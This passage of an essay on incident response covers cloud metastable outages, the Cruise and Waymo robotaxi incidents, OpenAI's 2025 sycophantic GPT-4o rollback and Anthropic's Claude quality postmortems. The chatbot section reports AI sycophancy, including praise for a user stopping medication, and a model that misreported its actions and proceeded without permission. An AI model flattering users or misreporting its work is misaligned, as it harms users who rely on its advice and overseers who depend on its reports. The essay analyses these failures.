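Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect on a real database handling about 6,200 requests a second. They cut the main server's processing power by 80 percent for ten seconds and then restored it. Successful requests fell by about 90 percent while attempts tripled, and the database did not recover during the rest of the 500-second test. It did recover when they shortened the cut to nine seconds or reduced the load by about 30 percent. An operator who undoes the trigger within seconds may therefore not need to do anything else, but one who acts slightly later will.

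They also searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, to which they added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and engineers cut load directly in over 55 percent. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable failures. The researchers had to use judgment because some reports did not clearly describe what kept the failure going. Companies also publish reports mostly on severe outages. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

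Designers can remove some of the danger in advance. Five months before the outage, a team that included AWS staff published *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulated server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server never recovered if its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did recover if the limit was 35. Clients gave up after five seconds, and the server needed 15 seconds to process 150 requests but only 3.5 to process 35. With a shorter queue, the server rejects more requests at first but answers the ones it accepts in time.

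### Clearing the backlog without a procedure

AWS had no established procedure for recovering the leases. It reports that engineers, careful not to cause further problems, tried several unnamed measures before finding a combination that worked. At 4:14 a.m., nearly two hours after the DNS repair, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the lease program. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish before they timed out. By 5:28 every physical machine in the region had a lease.

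Restarting only some of the machines at a time was probably also meant to limit the effects of any mistake, though AWS does not explain the choice. Because of the limits on incoming work, many customers who tried to start a server received an error message about too many requests. Engineers did not begin to relax the limits until 11:23 a.m.

One reason was that clearing the first backlog exposed a second, made up of hours of delayed network configuration updates. Every new server needs a network configuration, so some servers started but had no working network connection. The updates did not return to normal speed until 10:36 a.m.

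### A failover that removed healthy servers

The servers without connections then caused problems in another automatic system. AWS's *load balancers* share out requests among servers, test each server regularly and stop using any that fail. During the outage, new servers failed the test because their network configuration had not arrived, even though nothing was wrong with the servers themselves. Some passed the next test and failed the one after, so the system kept removing and restoring them. The extra work slowed the testing system, and the delays set off an automatic *failover*, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres that appears to be failing. The servers that remained in use could not always carry the load.

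AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failover, which restored all available healthy capacity and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after new servers were starting normally.

Switching off a safety mechanism during an outage can be right if its warnings have become unreliable. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 70 to carry its traffic. Forty fail their tests, but only five are broken. Removing all 40 leaves 60, so at least one request in seven gets no answer. If the service keeps all 100 in use, only about one request in twenty goes to a broken server. On an ordinary day, when only the five broken servers fail their tests, removing them is better.

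The failover removed capacity without a diagnosis, on the assumption that a failed test meant a broken server and that there was enough capacity elsewhere. The firms that stopped buying shares in May 2010 made a similar mistake, because withdrawing made sense for each firm only if others stayed. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in a failover. In the example, a limit of 20 servers would keep at least 80 in use even if 40 failed their tests, which would be enough to carry the traffic.

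Other automatic repairs at AWS relied on the part of the system that was failing. Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically replaces a server whose login credentials have expired. It tried this while new servers could not start, which left some customers' databases unusable. At 6:45 a.m. engineers stopped more replacements from piling up, but they did not finish restoring the databases until 4:05 a.m. the next day, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair. Retries have the same weakness on a smaller scale. This automatic act-first response works well against a brief fault but makes an overload worse.

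### What to undo, and what to change afterwards

Asking what changed last would have helped at Cloudflare, where the permissions change came 23 minutes before the first errors in the timeline. Reversing it would probably have produced good files again. But responders have to know about a change to reverse it. The engineering blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, points out that changes to configuration, data or automation triggered several recent outages, and that such changes often get less review than changes to code. AWS may have had no recent change to reverse, since the company blames a dormant fault and unlucky timing.

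Postmortems can also lead to harmful repairs if they misidentify what kept a failure going. Huang and colleagues describe a 2014 outage of SimpleDB, another AWS database, in which storage servers overloaded a shared service with retries and eventually stopped trying. Engineers decided that stopping had hindered the recovery, so they made the servers keep retrying. About a year later, endless retries sustained a similar failure in DynamoDB. After an incident in 2013, the music service Spotify added detailed logging of failed requests to help diagnose future incidents. During the next one, the logging made every retry use more resources and worsened the overload, much as Cloudflare's debugging software later slowed its traffic.

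After the 2025 outages, AWS and Cloudflare both promised changes that do not depend on predicting the next trigger. Cloudflare said it would add more switches to turn off individual features across its whole network, and would stop error reports from using up its machines' resources. A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December, affected 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In its *Code Orange* update of May 2026, Cloudflare said it had completed the programme, including safer ways to release configuration changes. AWS said it would fix the fault in its DNS automation, test how the lease program recovers, and limit incoming network updates according to how many are already waiting.

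## Driverless cars that must respond before they know what happened

Engineers at AWS and Cloudflare had hours to find a cause and try remedies. A driverless car may have only a second or two, and its software must decide what to do first, with no driver on board to overrule it. Two incidents in San Francisco show how this can go wrong. On 2 October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stood in the road waiting for remote staff to answer their requests.

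### Where a car can safely stop

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the document that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car should reach this state when it can't or shouldn't continue a trip. At levels 4 and 5, which cover cars that need no human driver, the software must be able to reach it by itself. A company can choose to let a person take over as well.

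The definition does not specify where the car should stop, so it may stop in its lane, move out of traffic first or drive back to its depot. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British glossary of automated driving, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might steer to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

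The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the risk does not have to be minimal in any objective sense. Whether stopping is fail-safe depends on where the car is and what has just happened.

Cruise dealt with faults in its own cars by ranking them according to how well the car could still drive:

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Response |
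|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keep working for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts safe driving at risk | Pull over to a safe place and park |
| 4 | Main driving system partly lost | Slow gradually to a stop, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Main driving system completely lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

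This scheme is sensible because a car attempts less as it becomes less capable. It also needs little diagnosis, since the software only has to work out what the car can still do. After a collision, however, the safest response depends on what the car has hit and where that person or object is now.

### Cruise: a pull-over based on a wrong diagnosis

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators after the collision, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

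At about 9:29 p.m., a pedestrian was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had paused in the lane next to the Cruise car when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had no passengers.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
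| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The software chose its response to a collision partly by what the car had hit and with which side. It worked out the side from the object's tracked position just before the impact. But the pedestrian was so low and close that the car's lidar (sensors that measure distance with lasers) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

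The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it classified this one as a side impact and drove forward at up to 7.7 mph to stop in the outermost lane. Exponent concluded that this misclassification was the root cause of the second movement.

The software was right about what the car had hit. After a collision, it treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. It still chose the wrong response because it misjudged her position.

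The second error was in the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the lane. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so pulling over would gain almost nothing, but the mislabelling led the software to keep looking for a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong classification.

Two other responses during those few seconds did help, and neither required the software to recognise a pedestrian. The car braked because something was in the road ahead, although by then the software was no longer tracking her reliably. It braked too late to avoid hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision. Later, her body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving capability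 and stopped the car, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, this rule responded to a reading without needing to explain it.

### Waiting for a person to look

The threshold model shows how sure the software should have been before it moved the car. Suppose that pulling over at once saves 1 unit of harm if nobody is under the car, by not blocking the lane until someone has checked the scene, and does 1,000 units of harm if somebody is, by dragging them. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,001. The software could hardly have justified that much confidence when the car had just hit a possible pedestrian and it was inferring that person's position from a glimpse of a leg.

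The car could have waited a few seconds for a person to check what had happened, but it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote assistance staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. According to notes a Cruise employee took the following week, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview either contractor.

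Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move off quickly because the public had criticised them for stopping and blocking streets. That concern was reasonable, since a stopped car can delay an ambulance or cause another crash. But Exponent, which was generally sympathetic to the car's performance before the impact, concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

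Information that reached one person did not necessarily reach the people in charge. Cruise first classified the event as a minor collision. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but the company as a whole did not learn of the dragging until 3:45 a.m., when an engineer who had examined the car's data posted a message. By then, senior staff had spent hours trying to correct news reports that did not mention the Nissan.

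### Whether to stop the fleet

On 3 October, Cruise's managers faced the same choice for the whole fleet. Engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until a quick fix was ready. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case".

Cruise then spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so the estimate implies an expected 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions by then.

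That makes Vogt's description look reasonable, but he did not have the estimate when he made the decision. He could only know that the cars might drag someone again under conditions nobody had yet worked out. Pausing the fleet would have cost Cruise money and brought bad publicity, but the company could have ended the pause at any time. Koopman thinks Cruise should have paused.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless fleet everywhere. In November it recalled the collision software on 950 cars and developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

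The update repaired the collision detection software, but Cruise did not say in the recall report whether its cars would also wait for remote staff after other collisions. If not, a different error about a person's position could still have made a car pull over. Knight Capital's 2011 repair was too specific in the same way. The update never had much of a test. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its software was still in use on public roads.

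### Waymo: the same question from many cars

Waymo's cars asked for help during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that videos showed Waymo cars standing in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

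Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, so the right response is normally to drive on with care. But sometimes the car first asks remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

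This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the disabled signals. This is plausible, but the company did not say how many requests the cars sent, how long the delays were or how many cars stopped, so its cars' contribution is unclear.

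A simple model shows why small power cuts might have given no warning. Suppose a company has 20 remote staff who each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. During a power cut, each car drives for four minutes, then stops and asks for confirmation. If the requests arrive evenly, the results are:

| Cars affected | Average stop for each request | Cars standing still at any moment |
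|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 seconds | 11 |
| 200 | 1 minute | 40 |
| 400 | 6 minutes | 240 |
| 800 | 16 minutes | 640 |

With 400 cars, the staff need ten minutes to answer every car once. Each car spends four of those minutes driving and six standing in the road. Going from 100 cars to 200 adds only half a minute to each stop, but going from 200 to 400 adds five. Unlike the customers' apps in the retry storm, a waiting car doesn't send more requests, so the queue can never be longer than the fleet, but in the worst case almost the whole fleet is standing still.

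Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so the problem may have been worse than a queue. A car that has received its answer still can't move if the one in front is waiting. Staff might then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent and doesn't show which cars are blocking which.

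The downside of a check (T in the threshold model) therefore depends on how many other cars are checking at the same time. A 30-second stop to confirm that an intersection is safe can be worthwhile even if the software is nearly always right, but a six-minute stop on a busy road is much harder to justify, especially when every nearby signal has gone dark for the same reason.

### Sharing one diagnosis across the fleet

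As the power cut continued, city officials urged people to stay off the streets, and Waymo paused its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Pulling over had injured the pedestrian in 2023, but here it was a good response because the cars were blocking traffic and none of them had just hit anyone. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), service was back to normal by Sunday evening.

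Waymo said it was updating its software to give every car information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and to keep updating its training for first responders.

The software change makes sense because once somebody has established that the power is out, every car can use the answer. In the model with 400 cars, halving the requests would cut the average stop from six minutes to two and the number of cars standing still from 240 to 80. Doubling the staff would also leave 80 cars standing, but the company would have to keep the extra people available for a rare event. Taking half the cars off the road would leave 40 standing.

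Fewer requests to remote workers also mean fewer chances for a person to notice a mistake. Police officers were directing traffic at some intersections, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. A traffic signal may also still be working during a power cut in the area. If a car's camera fails to detect its red light, information about the power cut makes the car more likely to conclude wrongly that the signal is dark. Wrong information about a power cut could also affect every car that receives it, whereas a remote worker's mistake usually affects one car.

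Cruise's software should have waited for a person before moving the car, but it didn't. Waymo's software waited for people to answer when too few were available. Whether a car should wait depends on how many cars are likely to need help at once. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and usually happen one at a time, so remote staff can examine each one before the car moves. Dark traffic signals can affect hundreds of cars at once, so most of those cars need a safe response that doesn't depend on an individual answer.

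The two kinds of request can still compete for the same staff. If they go into one queue and staff answer them in order, a car that hits someone during a power cut could wait six minutes behind requests about traffic lights. The company can avoid this by answering collision requests first. It would also need to keep the car stationary until someone answers.

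## Chatbots that changed for the worse: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

A chatbot that gets worse still answers every question, so its failure is harder to notice than a stopped Waymo car, and the company running it may not know for weeks that anything is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, then withdrew it within days without having isolated the cause. That summer, Anthropic took about a month to find three faults that were degrading some answers from its chatbot, Claude.

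### OpenAI withdraws an update

The update changed GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the new version as sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users shared screenshots of it praising whatever they wrote. One person said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

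Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm quickly because it did not require retraining or replacing the model. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

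OpenAI had good reasons to act before it understood the failure. The update was the likely cause. The previous version had been answering the same people's questions a few days earlier, so OpenAI had little reason to fear the kind of changed input that made Knight Capital's rollback harmful. Users would lose only whatever improvements the update had made. In the threshold model, p was high and R was low, while B was large because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

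The rollback may have returned users to a milder form of sycophancy, though, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

### How sure OpenAI was of the cause

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, after the rollback. The company gave a simple cause: it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, it gave more detail and expressed less certainty. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage postmortem for "an AI personality bug".

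OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy because together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting it. OpenAI thought users' ratings had probably amplified the effect, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

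Like the shop operator, OpenAI faced several changes that arrived together. She can undo one and leave the others in place, but once training has combined several changes in one set of parameters, nobody can simply take one out. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have had to train more versions with different combinations of changes and compare them. It does not report such a test in either post. OpenAI stated the cause as a fact in the first post, but used "may have" and "likely" in the second. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so users did not have to wait for OpenAI to establish the cause.

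### Why the tests had looked good

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. Automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

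The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn better ratings. A model that flatters people should do well on such a test, so releasing the update to a few users first gave no warning.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people were uneasy about it. It released the update and later said that was the wrong decision. Under the threshold model, weak evidence could have justified a delay. Suppose a harmful update would do 20 times as much damage as a needless week's wait, and another week of testing would reveal the harm. OpenAI should then have waited if it put the chance of harm above one in 21. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little by getting it a week later.

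The argument is weaker if testers are often uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI has not said how often that happens, so an outsider can't tell how much the testers' doubts should have raised the estimate.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results were good. It has since cancelled at least one release partly because of such problems. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

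### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic runs several versions of Claude, with names such as Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use them through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that entered this system within three weeks:

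| Fault | Began | What it did | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Repair released from 4 September, complete on 18 September |
| Stray text | 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | 28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Word selection | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

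The routing fault initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's service, the share of requests affected never rose above 0.18 percent. Anthropic gives no such figures for the other two faults.

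Users' reports seemed to contradict each other, but all of them could be accurate. Routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server would probably stay there. One person could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model had no trouble. A third might find a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence. To Anthropic, the deterioration looked random, and nothing suggested a single cause.

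One early rollback may have added to the confusion. In a notice quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that a new version of the software that runs its models had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, and that it had rolled the change back for that model. The dates match those of the stray-text fault, so Anthropic was able to reverse one change without first telling all the faults apart. But the routing fault remained, and complaints rose sharply the next day. Anyone judging the rollback by total complaints would have concluded that it had failed.

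### A workaround that hid another fault

The word-selection fault came from an attempt to fix an earlier problem. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and chooses at random among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared on Google's chips when Claude was set to choose without randomness, and added a workaround.

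Engineers later found that this happened because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so the steps could differ on which token was most probable. In late August 2025, Anthropic released new code that dealt with the mismatch and removed the workaround, which it believed it no longer needed.

However, the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the chips used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests. The error could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

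The diagnosis of the mismatch was correct but did not cover everything the workaround did. If Anthropic had released the new code first and removed the workaround a few weeks later, the removal would have been the likely cause of any new trouble, and Anthropic would have had only one small change to reverse.

Anthropic ended this fault partly by acting without proof. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 because users' complaints matched the fault, and for Sonnet 4 even though a long investigation had failed to reproduce the fault there. Finally, it replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly slower. R was low in each case, so it made sense not to wait for certainty.

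### Why the search took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. In the threshold model's terms, it had to consider that the complaints might be a false alarm. It began to investigate in late August, when the complaints grew more frequent and persisted. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, shows that by 9 September the company had found and fixed two faults but was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. The company announced on 12 September that it had found the root causes.

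Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. The company says this was because the tests were too noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. To see how noise can hide a small fault, suppose that 5 percent of a model's answers are poor on an ordinary day, and that a fault spoils another 0.8 percent. In a test of 500 questions, the number of poor answers rises from 25 to about 29, but chance alone often moves it by five in either direction. If the fault spoils 16 percent of answers instead, the number rises to about 100, far more than chance would explain.

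Even a much larger test would have missed the routing fault if its questions went straight to the right servers. Anthropic later promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system to catch faults like this.

Random failures are also hard to reproduce. If 0.8 percent of new requests go to the wrong server, an engineer would need to send a user's prompt about 370 times to have a 95 percent chance of reaching that server at least once, and even then the answer might look fine.

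The easiest alternative was to read the conversations that had gone wrong, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit how and when its engineers can see exchanges with Claude, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect people who tell a chatbot private things, but they left the engineers with fewer examples from which to reproduce the faults. Anthropic said it would build tools for investigating feedback without weakening these protections. In the meantime it asked users to report more, so the search depended on people willing to share their conversations.

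### One version to restore, or many

OpenAI had a single recent release, which reached all users within two days, and could return to the previous version. Anthropic had faults in different parts of its system, on different hardware, that began on different dates. Each part had an earlier state that worked, but restoring any one part would have ended only some of the complaints.

Anthropic could in principle have restored everything to its state on 4 August. Like OpenAI's rollback, this would have required no diagnosis, but it would also have undone weeks of unrelated changes across several kinds of hardware, possibly including security fixes. The old software might also not have worked with surrounding systems that had since changed. R would have been far higher than for OpenAI. Such a drastic step would have been hard to justify in early August, when less than 1 percent of one model's requests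 were affected and the complaints might have meant nothing.

The comparison does not show that OpenAI's engineers were better at handling incidents. The flattery affected all users, and anyone could recognise it in a screenshot. If OpenAI had released three separate changes over three weeks, each to a different group of users, it might have taken as long as Anthropic did.

### When nothing crashes

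Anthropic responds much faster when Claude returns errors than when it returns bad answers. On 16 June 2026, about 10 percent of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail. Anthropic announced an investigation six minutes later, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). In a similar incident in September, the announcement took seven minutes and the errors ended after 80 minutes, according to its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The routing fault of 2025 affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests than the 10 percent that failed in June, but Anthropic took days to connect the rise in complaints with the change that had caused it.

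A computer can count failed requests, but companies can only partly automate judging whether an answer is bad. Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy when people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. A company that watched only the overall figure could miss a sharp rise in one subject. The classifier can also be wrong, so someone would need to check any alarm based on it.

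Another reason complaints are a poor guide is that some people will like the version the company wants to withdraw, as the users in OpenAI's A/B test apparently did. They may protest after a correct rollback, and people harmed by flattery may never complain, because they enjoyed it. OpenAI therefore could not have judged its rollback by whether users were happier the next day.

### The Claude Code postmortem of 2026

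The same difficulties returned in the spring of 2026, when users complained for six weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Their symptoms varied with when they used it and which features they relied on, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes. By 14 April the complaints had reached the business press, where Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, covered them. Nine days later, Anthropic published a detailed postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which blamed three changes to the software around the model:

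| Change | Released | Reversed or repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default level of reasoning cut from high to medium, to shorten delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had cut the reasoning deliberately and told users about it. In its tests, the cut had made answers slightly less capable and delays much shorter. Users complained soon afterwards, and Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find before restoring the old default. The cause was never hidden, and the company was slow to reverse the cut because it had misjudged what its customers wanted.

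Claude Code was supposed to clear its earlier reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug caused it to keep clearing its reasoning at every later step. As a result, Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd decisions. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions, made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

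The instruction to keep answers short limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed the lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction caused a 3 percent drop, and they reversed the change at once. OpenAI had used the system prompt as its quick remedy in 2025, but this case shows that changing it can do harm that ordinary testing misses, so R is small for a new instruction only if someone measures its side effects.

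### Whether response and monitoring improved

Anthropic began investigating sooner in 2026, in early March, days after the first change. But the whole episode lasted 47 days, compared with 44 in 2025 (counting until the routing repair reached Amazon's service). The times for individual faults show no clear trend either, at roughly 30, 8 and 17 days in 2025 and 34, 15 and 4 in 2026.

Anthropic had promised better monitoring in September 2025, but neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of Claude Code initially reproduced the problems. Willison (2026) remarked that the many complaints had turned out to have real causes. Engineers' tests did find the fault in the system prompt within four days, but only because the engineers were already looking for one. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually and have more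 of its staff use the public version.

Anthropic also asked two versions of Claude to review the code that had introduced the reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the engineers already knew which changes to show the models.

OpenAI may have handled one later incident faster. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that in May 2026 the head of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, acknowledged two bugs that had degraded answers for 48 hours, and declared them fixed the next day. The account is brief and secondhand, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's monitoring in general.

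OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides better evidence that the company had improved its diagnosis. It explains why OpenAI's models had a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175 percent. Staff noticed but weren't alarmed. Some months later, after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, they found that a "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5 percent of answers but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent in that personality's answers as in all the others.

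Staff then compared training answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with creatures higher. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as training material. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex telling the model not to mention goblins. It also published a command that let users restore the goblins.

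OpenAI published much better evidence for this diagnosis than for its account of the flattery of 2025. The task was easier, since a program can count the word "goblin" and most of the cases came from one setting. OpenAI could also take months because the goblins were doing little harm. A similar delay with the flattering update would have left millions of people with bad advice.

OpenAI now publishes more about its smaller updates too. It did not announce the April 2025 update beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, distinguishes versions of the same model by their month of release, which makes it easier to match a complaint to a change. In late October 2026, the company released a less flattering model for ChatGPT's free users. Infobae reports that OpenAI disclosed higher rates of factual error for the new model than for the version from three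 weeks earlier, on all six of its measures. The new model's score on a set of health questions also fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. But OpenAI's announcement did not compare how much the two versions flattered people, so users could see some of the new model's drawbacks but had to trust OpenAI that it flattered them less.

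## AI agents that repair computer systems

Anthropic asked Claude to review code only after its engineers had found the faulty change. Some companies now go further and let an AI agent handle an incident itself by reading the logs, running commands and changing the live system. Like the operator in the shop, the agent must choose whether to diagnose the failure or respond first, but it can carry out a bad decision much faster. It can also restart a machine without knowing what is wrong, as people have long done.

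### Restarts that need no diagnosis

In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed building internet services so that a restart is always safe. The only way to stop a crash-only program is to crash it, and it runs its crash-recovery code every time it starts. Programs have to survive crashes anyway, and crashing can be a faster way to restart. In an informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to reboot cleanly and 48 seconds to reboot after a crash, with no loss of important data. In most software, recovery code runs rarely and is hard to test, so running it at every start should also make it more reliable.

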